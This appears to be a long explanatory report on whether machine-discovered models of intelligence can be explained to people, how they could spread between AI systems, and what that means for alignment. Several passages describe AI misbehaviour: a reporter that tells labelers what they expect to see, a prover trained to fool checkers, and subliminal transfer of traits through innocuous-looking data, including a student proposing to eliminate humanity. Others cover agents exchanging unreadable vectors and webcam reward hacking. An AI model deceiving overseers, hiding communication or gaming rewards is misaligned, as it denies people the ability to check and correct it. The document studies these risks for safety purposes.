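Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if the 13 concepts are the sample. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is considerably weaker than the published figure suggests.

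The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, although the researchers did run this comparison with their student networks. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or they may have learned to look for strange moves whenever a puzzle came from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but they think experienced players would be less susceptible to it. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty, and "correct" meant choosing AlphaZero's move. In their comments, grandmasters often mentioned that move and then chose another.

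Schut and colleagues reasonably call the study a proof of concept. It is good evidence that people can learn some machine-discovered ideas without an explanation in words, but weak evidence about how many they could learn. The students were also exceptional, so ideas they could barely grasp might be well beyond most people. Slower learning across a whole community may help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared.

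A model of intelligence would be harder to teach than a chess concept. AlphaZero could supply as many examples as the researchers needed, each with a preferred move. The grandmasters also learned a few ideas separately, without having to understand how AlphaZero combines them. Even the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, so a grandmaster would find it hard to teach one without showing the same puzzles.

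### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for concepts like these. Chess players already talk about forks and pins, which saves them from describing the positions of the pieces each time. People can also combine words, as in "houseboat". A new word might prevent a common mistake too. If researchers call a part of a network that responds to cheerful text a "sentiment" neuron, they may assume that it works like the human concept, whereas an unfamiliar label would remind them to check.

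The proposal doesn't guarantee understanding, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. A person can use a name without knowing what it means. They argue that a useful new word must refer to something just beyond what the learner already understands and be neither too detailed nor too vague.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 3, a small Google language model. They added new words to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent those words. One word was trained on examples in which a user asked for an answer using the new word and the reply was a single sentence. Others were trained on flattering answers, wrong answers and so on.

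They then asked the model what the new words meant. Nobody had trained it to describe them, but its account of the word for wrong answers included the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such descriptions, the researchers replaced the new word in a prompt with its description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

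The figures below show how far each method moved the model from its normal behaviour towards that of the training examples. A score of 100% means the model's behaviour matched the examples, and a higher score means it went beyond them. For the longer descriptions, another model first summarised Gemma's answers to 12 questions about the word.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
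|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions usually worked well, though not for the habit of saying "like". Most of these concepts were human ones that the researchers had chosen in advance, which made the descriptions easier to judge. A harder test used answers that a stronger model, Gemini, scored as more probable than a reference answer, a quality people have no ready word for. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time with a new word for the quality, but 28% of the time when the researchers put examples in the prompt. So a word can convey a complicated machine preference to another machine, but the experiment didn't test whether any person understood it.

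A description can be accurate enough to control a machine and still tell people nothing, so whether people understand it has to be tested separately. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" passes the plug-in test because models respond to it, but a person would not guess that it means "brief".

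### Two ways to answer a question

A description can also make perfect sense to people without reflecting what the AI knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal state, but they can train it only on cases where they know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, the direct translator, finds what the AI knows and puts it into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person looking at the camera would believe and gives that as its answer.

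| What has happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place and visible | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty stand | No | No |
| A thief has taken it and put a photograph of it in front of the camera | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only in the last case. But people who see a diamond on camera would label that case "yes", so adding it to the training data would reward the wrong reporter. Better sensors and more careful investigation would catch this thief, but a more elaborate deception could still fool the people who write the labels.

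Christiano and colleagues considered ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters, and looked for a case in which each would fail. A translator has to connect the AI's concepts with human ones, and if the two are very different, that might be more complicated than simulating a person. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so their failure to find one doesn't show that ordinary training usually produces human simulators.

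The same difficulty would arise if people asked an AI how it solves problems. They could reward explanations that fit their own theories of intelligence, and the AI could learn to give those explanations. When Claude described adding 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, its account was plausible because people do add that way. If an AI had found an unfamiliar model of intelligence, the true explanation might seem less plausible than a familiar but false one.

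Natural latents might make translation easier. If people and the AI both have a concept of the diamond's location that meets Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, their theorem shows that a translation between the two concepts exists. But it doesn't provide a way to train a reporter to use that translation.

Experiments have tested an easier version of the problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, on a standard measure of how well a method separates true from false statements. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

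This result is encouraging because the models still represented the truth while giving the wrong answer. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the correct answers. They also looked for a yes-or-no judgment, which is much simpler than an account of how an AI thinks.

### Training for explanations that people can check

People could train an AI to produce arguments that are easy to check, instead of trying to read its internal state. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school-level mathematics problems.

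One experiment used a strong model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether each was correct. The prover was sometimes rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and at other times for wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier was then retrained to catch those mistakes, and the process was repeated. Over time, a convincing style alone should become less effective at persuading the verifier, because a prover rewarded for wrong solutions can copy it.

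A model trained only to get the right answer became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to judge. People checking solutions under a time limit made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised ones as on less optimised ones. Training with a verifier made correct solutions easier for people to check, even though the only judge during training was a small model. However, the model trained this way gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone. The researchers called this loss a "legibility tax".

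As training went on, people also became worse at spotting errors in the misleading prover's solutions, so the method produced a better deceiver as well as a helpful explainer. Anyone who wanted to use only the helpful one would have to be sure which one they had.

Later work has tried to avoid the loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves a strong solver unchanged and trains a separate translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The solver then only has to find the right answer. If a weaker checker can follow the translation, people may be able to follow it too.

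These methods are best suited to showing that an answer is correct. A solution can be correct and easy to check even if the model found the answer in some other way. This matters a great deal if people want to know how the model adds, not just whether a sum is right. Training also relies on problems with known answers, and nobody has those for models of intelligence.

### When communication should succeed

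An AI should be able to explain its model of intelligence if all the conditions below hold. Some have experimental support in narrow settings, but no experiment has tested them together.

| Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The AI's concepts correspond to concepts that people have | **Partial.** AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a translation under strict assumptions, but researchers dispute how far networks converge. |
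| People can learn the concepts they lack | **Some.** Four grandmasters improved on AlphaZero's puzzles, in a small study without a control group. |
| Someone can find the important concepts without knowing them in advance | **Some, in chess.** Schut and colleagues' method found teachable concepts, but removed more than 98% of its candidates. |
| People and the AI have words that mean the same to both | **Partial.** Gemma could often describe new words for human concepts, but "lack" controlled machines without making sense to people. |
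| The AI reports what it knows, even when people would believe something else | **Weak.** Probes recovered the truth from models with planted errors. No known method is sure to rule out a human simulator. |
| People can check the explanation | **Some, in school mathematics.** Kirchner and colleagues made solutions easier to check, at a cost in accuracy. |
| The explanation describes how the AI actually works | **Weak.** Checking that an answer is correct doesn't test this, and researchers have verified only narrow accounts of a model's workings. |
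| People can combine the parts into a model that they can use to predict and modify the system | **None for a general problem-solver.** The grandmasters learned separate concepts, and nobody has taught people a complete machine-discovered model of intelligence. |

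## How could a model that people do not understand spread among AI systems?

An AI system that can't explain its model of intelligence to people might still pass it to other AI systems. The receiving systems wouldn't have to understand the model either, as long as they could run it. An AI system could pass on the model as copied weights, training data, text, code or internal states, or as part of a successor it helped to design. People could read some of these exchanges but not others.

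### Copying the weights

Copying a network's weights is the surest way to spread a model that people don't understand, because the copy can do everything the original can. The weights of Disco103, the learning rule that Google DeepMind's search discovered, contain the whole rule in about 3 megabytes. Weights behave almost identically on any suitable computer, but Thompson's evolved circuit couldn't be copied this way because it also depended on the patch of silicon where it had evolved.

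People can read every number in the file and still not know what procedure the numbers encode. But if researchers ever work out how one copy works, they will understand all the others too.

A developer who already has a different network can't easily extract a method from the copied weights and add it to their own network. They would normally have to train their network to imitate the original.

### A teacher that loved owls

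In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The outputs do not show how the teacher produced them, so the student may learn to give the same answers by a different procedure. Distillation can therefore spread an ability without spreading the opaque model behind it. It can also spread things that nobody intended to pass on.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to prefer owls and had it produce data containing only numbers. In a typical version of the experiment, the teacher continues a list such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more random numbers. The researchers discard every answer that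 contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest, which doesn't include the instruction about owls.

When Cloud and colleagues then questioned the student, it named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same one 12% of the time. Preferences also passed through computer code. A teacher that gave harmful answers passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one such student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student shared the same underlying model.

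It is hard to tell a teacher model's number sequences from ordinary ones by inspecting them. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to do this. It scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

### Why unrelated numbers can carry a preference

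Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. It assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the teacher has moved only slightly from that starting point. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference. Let J be a table of how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

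```
student's change = η × Jᵀ × J × Δ
```

Here η is the learning rate, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the matching entries of the student's and teacher's changes and adding the results gives η|JΔ|², which can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about.

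For example, imagine that a teacher and a student start as identical networks with two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. Each network's answer to a number question is a + b, and the strength of its preference for owls is b. Giving the teacher a stronger preference for owls raises its b to 1.1, so its answer rises from 2 to 2.1. Training the student to answer 2.1 raises both of its weights equally, to 1.05. This strengthens the student's preference for owls, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

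Suppose a different network answers number questions with a − b, and starts with a at 3 and b at 1. Training it to output 2.1 raises a to 3.05 and lowers b to 0.95. This student learns to give the same number, but its preference for owls weakens.

The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will also move the student towards the teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that when a teacher moves further from the shared starting point, the student may recover a smaller share of the change. The theorem shows that a shared starting point helps, but it doesn't rule out transfer between unrelated models.

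Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied what the student acquires. They measured the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" caused in a model's internal activity. This shift is a list of numbers called a steering vector. When they removed it from the teacher while the teacher generated data, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they added it to a model without the instruction, the number sequences that model generated passed on the preference. Training gave the student a similar shift, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect on the student's behaviour.

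Students also picked up random vectors, which don't correspond to any trait that people have a name for. Training data can therefore carry an internal change that nobody could describe in words, though these random changes did not give the students a recognisable new trait.

### Which students pick it up?

Later studies confirmed the effect but found that it varies. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with 7 billion weights. After training on numbers from a teacher told to favour Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred.

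The training method also matters. Many of these experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt included the standard instructions from its training, but in 13% when it did not.

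Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree with part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In October they reported transfer between different models, and even when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia. The table covers many training runs on number sequences, and the gains are increases in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control student | Median gain in those runs |
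|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different model family | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer does not require a shared starting point, but it was usually slight without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at modeling language.

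Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word-fragment, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. This kind of transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities can include those of animal names even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of a similar calculation, transfer fell sharply.

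Subliminal learning shows that AI systems can pass traits to one another through data that look meaningless to people. But all these studies tested simple traits, and none shows that AI systems can pass on a complicated procedure the same way. A liking for owls may amount to little more than one direction in a network's activity, while a method for solving open-ended problems would almost certainly need much more.

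### Sharing text and code

An AI system could also write its method down as instructions or a program. Another system could use it at once without any training, even if the two had nothing in common except the language. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) says that deployed systems of cooperating agents communicate only in natural language, because every model can handle it. (An agent here is a language model that carries out a task, often with tools.)

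People can read these messages and use stored conversations to trace what went wrong, but they may not understand everything they read. For example, AlphaEvolve wrote a game-playing program in ordinary code, yet nobody could justify the program's delay of exactly 500 rounds.

Ordinary prose written by one model can also pass a hidden preference to another model trained on it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase texts. Training a second model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal, so a person who understood every sentence would still have misjudged the effect of training on them.

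Carter worries that when AI agents form their own research communities and work on shared problems, they could gradually develop conventions that people can't follow. His example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. He reports that users registered more than 2.5 million agents and that some of the agents stopped using English. He gives no examples of their messages, and says the site is much closer to "AI slop" than to science. People registered these agents and could have told them how to write, so the change of language doesn't show that the agents had ideas they couldn't express in English.

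### Exchanging vectors in place of words

Agents can also communicate without words. A language model normally turns its internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, into one word-fragment at a time, and the next agent turns those fragments back into numbers. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods that pass the numbers on directly. A single fragment carries at most about 15 to 17 bits of information, while an internal state has room for tens of thousands. But a written message can contain many fragments, and the receiver may not use everything in an internal state.

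The simplest way to send a vector is to place it where a word would go. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the receiving agent's input contains ordinary words and, between two markers, the sender's internal states. A small trained component adjusts these states so that the receiver can use them.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS that needs no extra training. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn:

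1. The planner reads the question. It feeds its final internal state back in as its next input, after a fixed calculation has put the state into a suitable form. It does this up to 80 times without writing a word.
2. The system copies the planner's key-value cache to the critic. This cache is the store of numbers that the model consults about everything it has read and calculated so far.
3. The critic continues from there, almost as if it had done the planner's work itself. It passes its own cache to the refiner, which passes one to the solver.
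4. The solver writes the answer in words.

Across nine sets of test questions, LatentMAS in this arrangement was on average 2.8% more accurate than a team that exchanged text. In another arrangement, it was 4.6% more accurate. It generated 71% to 84% fewer word fragments and was about four times as fast. The more widely quoted gain of 14.6% is over a single model. Text was more accurate in some tests. On one set of school mathematics problems, the smallest team scored 89.8% with text and 88.2% with vectors.

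These teams could share caches directly because their members used the same model. Different models need a translator between their internal states. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes one for different Qwen3 models. When the receiver had not seen the sender's information, the method beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and models. The gain between Qwen and Meta's Llama was much smaller in *J-Comm* (2026), where the receiver correctly answered an average of 75 of 198 science questions, compared with 73 using text. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) used a compact translator in early experiments and reported communication 8.5 times faster than text.

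Better scores don't prove that the receiver is using the sender's ideas. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing each message with one that the sender had produced for a different question. On a set of mathematics problems, the real messages raised a small Qwen model's score by 15 percentage points. The replacements still raised it by 8.3 points, so more than half of the gain did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which exchanging internal states worked as well as exchanging text, but never better.

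People can't read the vectors without tools, and a tool may recover only part of the content. However, this route mainly carries work in progress. The receiver's weights don't change, so a method carried in a cache would be lost at the end of the task unless someone stored it, sent it on or used it for training. Even a trained connection may help only with the task it was trained for. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one such connection gave no detectable benefit in initial tests on other tasks.

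### Designing a successor

An AI system that helps build its successor could use several of these routes at once. It might write the training code, generate some of the data and recommend which version to keep. People could read the code and sample the data but couldn't read the procedure in the finished weights. The successor might even learn by an opaque rule like Disco103.

Models often learn from data that earlier models produced. Cloud and colleagues warn that if a model becomes misaligned during development, the data it produces could pass the misalignment to later versions, even after developers remove obvious signs of it from the data. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he thinks the largest AI companies are more likely to pass on misalignment by accident than through misuse.

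The risk probably depends on whether developers build the successor from the same base weights as the model that generated the data. If they do, the conditions resemble the first row of Tang and colleagues' table. If they start from scratch, the results are more likely to resemble the lower rows, where number data usually had little effect. Stronger evidence would require experiments over several generations of a large model.

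This route is also the only one that could easily change the method as it spreads. An AI system could replace part of the method in each successor, and an explanation of one generation might then not fit the next. But Wen's survey has found this kind of self-improvement only in limited settings so far.

### How quickly could a method spread?

Suppose that in each generation, 30% of the AI systems that don't yet use a method adopt it, and none give it up. This figure is invented. After one generation 30% have it, and 70% don't. After two, 70% of that 70% still don't, which leaves 49%, so 51% have it. The general formula is

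```
share using the method after n generations = 1 - 0.7ⁿ
```

At this rate, 66% of systems would use the method after three generations, 76% after four and 83% after five. If generations were short, most systems could therefore be using it before researchers had studied it for long.

In practice, several things would slow the spread, including incompatibility between systems. If half of all systems were incompatible with the method, only about 42% would have it after five generations, and the share could never pass 50%. Incompatibility hardly matters when systems share the method as code. It matters most when they share it as internal states, which need a translator, or through subliminal learning, which is weak between most unrelated models.

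Developers also need a reason to adopt a method. Testing takes time, and a method that works well in one setting may work less well in another, as Disco103 did in Gaspard's tests.

Adoption would also be less smooth than the formula implies. Many AI products run on a few companies' models, so one company could add a new method to thousands of products, or remove it, with a single update.

### Keeping exchanges readable

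The most direct safeguard is to keep using text. Liu favours a compromise in which agents use words where people need to oversee them, such as in final answers and justifications, and vectors for intermediate messages. That would save time, but people who wanted to know how the agents solved a problem would most need to read the intermediate messages.

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, teams that communicated in text took about four times as long as those that exchanged vectors and generated three to six times as many word fragments. The text-based teams were also slightly less accurate on average, though Wenzel's study suggests that the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. A company running millions of such exchanges would have a strong financial reason to switch to vectors.

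Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that converts an agent's internal steps into text. Users could turn it on only when they wanted to inspect something, which would take less computation than using text throughout. But they would still need evidence that the text matched the agent's internal steps. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was readable but did not match the calculation it had performed.

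Developers can also train models to write reasoning that is easier to check. They would then have to accept the loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues measured, or pay to run and check a separate translator.

Readable text is not enough if developers train on it, because of effects like the one Gisler and colleagues found. Cloud and colleagues therefore suggest that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave. Developers would have to record which model produced each dataset and what that model had been trained on, and get the same information from outside suppliers. They could also look for the transfer itself. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and blocked hidden preferences without harming performance on the intended task, though the preferences tested were for favourite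 animals.

Carter proposes tools that track how concepts change in research communities of AI agents, so that people can see where the agents' science begins to diverge from ours. Researchers would need to start tracking while the agents still wrote in a language people could read, because otherwise they would have little to compare later messages with.

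## What would such a model change for aligning AI with human values?

To align an AI system, developers have to give it a goal, correct it when it pursues something else, and make sure the correction lasts when the system changes. They already find this difficult with trained networks. An opaque model of intelligence would make some of these tasks harder, including giving the system a goal.

### Describing a diamond to an AI

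People state goals in human concepts, so an AI that reasons with other concepts needs a translation of those goals. Alignment researchers call the problem of finding this translation the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to describe the world.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, simplified the problem to writing a program that makes as much diamond as possible, given almost unlimited computing power. Diamond, unlike happiness or fairness, can be defined precisely, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

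Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, describes two obstacles to giving an AI a goal involving diamonds. Programmers may not know what diamonds are made of, because physicists may yet find something beneath quarks. Or they may know exactly what a diamond is but be unable to find diamonds in the AI's model of the world. An opaque model would create the second obstacle. For example, one of the programs that Hutter's ideal agent AIXI considers might track every atom in the universe, but there is no general rule for counting the diamonds in the program's model. Programmers could reward AIXI for seeing diamonds through a webcam, but it could earn that reward by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

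Designers might restrict an AI to hypotheses they understand. In Arbital's example, an AI built to make diamonds considers only universes made of the indivisible atoms of 19th-century physics, so a short program can count the diamonds in each one. No such universe directly matches the results of quantum experiments. The simplest hypothesis left is that a giant computer, built of these old-fashioned atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the AI's webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer instead of in ours, even though its designers could understand its hypotheses.

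According to Arbital, a practical AI would probably run into this problem long before it had to revise physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent ordinary things.

### From four squares to five

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what an agent faces when it replaces the model that defines its goal. In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth square has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares, and its goal doesn't specify a utility for the fifth.

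De Blanc's method is to build a map, φ, from the new squares to the old ones. Each new square gets the average utility of the old squares it maps to, weighted by probability:

```
U_new(square) = Σ φ(old square, given new square) × U_old(old square)
```

The table shows the map that de Blanc's program found. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, which is to stand on the second of the four old squares.

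| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "old square 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

To find φ, the program also looked for a second map, from the old squares back to the new ones, and adjusted both until each model could imitate the other as well as possible. Suppose the agent is on new square 4 and moves right. Square 4 maps to old square 3, moving right in the old model leads to old square 4, and that maps back to new square 5, which is correct. The same procedure is less accurate from new square 2, where it gives a 72% probability of landing on new square 4 and only 28% for new square 3, the correct square. A model with four squares can't exactly imitate one with five, so the program minimised the total error over both actions and what the agent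 would see.

The original goal carried over as most people would expect, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. De Blanc also reports that translating a position into the old model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but translating the new middle square this way recovers it only 28% of the time. Under the second goal, the middle square ends up worth about half as much as the target, though nobody chose that value.

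De Blanc's method could suit an opaque model because it uses only the structure of the two models and ignores what their states are called. A computer could therefore use it to carry a goal into a new model that nobody understood. But in the corridor example, people could see that the result was sensible only because they understood both corridors. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

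Some goals should be easier to carry over to a new model than others. De Blanc also describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but then adopts a quantum model that may not contain atoms at all. Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, so a new model that makes the same predictions about separate parts of the region should still determine it. Their theorem does not guarantee this for concepts that aren't natural latents, and many human values may depend on such concepts.

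### Which things do people care about?

A translation can also settle moral questions without anyone noticing. Once a diamond-making AI discovers neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If someone redefined "person" by brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition would include or exclude chimpanzees, whether or not its author had thought about them. An opaque model of intelligence could raise the same question about every kind of mind, because it might divide minds into parts we have no words for. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks how a program trained only on answers to objective questions could get such cases right, since those answers seem to contain no information about values.

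Some difficulties in aligning AI with human values would remain even if people understood the AI perfectly. Values are hard to state even in human concepts. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they are mostly implicit and come from mechanisms that evolved at different times for different purposes, so no single utility function can capture them. According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), people can communicate only some of their values, and an AI has to predict the rest. That prediction gets harder as the AI becomes more capable. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that the meaning of a value can change after developers have written it down. For example, whether a person or a machine wrote a text became a pressing ethical question only when millions of people began to write with AI.

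A more hopeful argument starts from the claim that people can care only about things they can understand or influence. If so, an AI only has to find the fairly simple part of its world model that covers what people care about, and avoid disturbing those things in ways people couldn't follow. It doesn't have to translate the whole model. Similarly, a doctor's patients can tell whether they feel better without knowing any biochemistry.

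Critics of this argument point out that people sought delicious food for thousands of years without understanding its chemistry or their own brains. Defenders can reply that people at least understood what food was. But a poison can harm someone through chemistry they have never heard of. So even if the argument is right about what an AI should protect, the AI still has to work out how its actions would affect those things, and people may be unable to check its answer.

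### Repairing a cause or hiding a symptom

A theory helps people correct faults, as McDougall's rule for the sorting network shows. The rule is to write the smallest number larger than the last one written. Taken literally, it turns the list 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 and loses a 2. Anyone who knows the rule can predict that a system following it will fail on every list with a repeated number, and that a proper repair must make it count repeats. Developers who didn't know the rule might notice a few wrong answers and retrain the system until it got those lists right, but they wouldn't know whether it had learned to count repeats or had only memorised the corrections.

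People can test a sorting method by running it on a million more lists. Alignment is harder to test because nobody can list all the situations that matter. Developers had trouble with this even in a board game, when they built defences for KataGo.

Nate Soares thinks people already mistake suppressing an AI's bad behavior for fixing its cause. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he complains that AI companies use "alignment" to mean things like a model not saying bad words. A model that answers moral questions well has mainly shown that it can predict what people want to hear. Soares would be more impressed if researchers could hand-write small programs that do part of what a network has learned, or predict its strange failures before any test reveals them. If several teams could do this, he thinks regulators might be able to follow a scientific consensus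 about which systems were safe to develop further. Researchers could do neither with a model they still didn't understand.

He doesn't expect understanding to be enough. Someone who wants to know whether Bob would make a safe dictator could first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. A theory of the AI's thinking could help people predict what it would do once they could no longer stop it, but they would be relying on a new theory in conditions where they had never tested it. Even Newton's mechanics, which had an enormous record of success, gives wrong answers near the speed of light.

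Soares also predicts that researchers trying to understand a system well enough to redirect it will find ways to make it more powerful before they learn how to redirect it.

One commenter replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published theory of flight was wrong, collected their own data by testing gliders, and solved steering once they had a glider good enough to practise on. Their work is good evidence that a science can grow out of building things. Whether AI can develop the same way depends on how bad the early failures are. The Wrights could learn from a crashed glider, but Soares worries about a system so powerful that nobody gets a second attempt.

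### When an AI changes itself

If developers aligned one system and it then redesigned itself or trained a successor, their evidence of alignment would come from the old system. The new system might represent the world differently, which would bring back de Blanc's problem of translating goals from one model of the world to another, and small translation errors could build up over several generations. A successor might also pick up unwanted traits through subliminal learning.

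In *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Mayer proposes to avoid part of this by designing the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of growing them through training. The algorithms would then stay fixed while the system's model of the world changed. One commenter doubted that anyone could keep a changing system on target without a good model of how it would change.

Another participant replied that general constraints might be enough. For example, one rule could be that an agent accepts a change to itself only if it expects the new version to serve its present goals at least as well. People can state that rule without knowing how the agent thinks. However, the agent has to predict what its new version will do, so the rule protects its goals only as well as the agent understands that version. The rule will also preserve any subtle mistakes in its present goals.

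An AI might understand an opaque model better than people do, and so be the best judge of whether its successor had the same goals. Developers would then rely on that AI's honesty as well as its competence.

### Williams's argument

Williams makes a much stronger claim, that no AI can stay reliably aligned unless it contains his functional model of intelligence. His argument in *The Recursive Coherence Principle* runs roughly as follows:

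1. A complex intelligent system is made of parts that each reason in their own concepts.
2. To reason across those parts, it needs a shared set of concepts, and a map into it that keeps each part's concepts distinct and preserves the relations between them.
3. The system must be able to test whether any chain of reasoning, however long, is coherent.
4. The functional model is the only known structure that can run this test and repair what fails it, so coherence requires the functional model.
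5. A system that loses coherence can't reliably preserve its goals, so alignment requires the functional model too.

His second paper, *Why AI Alignment Is Not Reliably Achievable Without a Functional Model*, restates the claim in model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make a set of sentences true. It treats coherence when new concepts arise as a requirement for lasting alignment, and concludes that a system lacking any of the six internal functions can't maintain that coherence.

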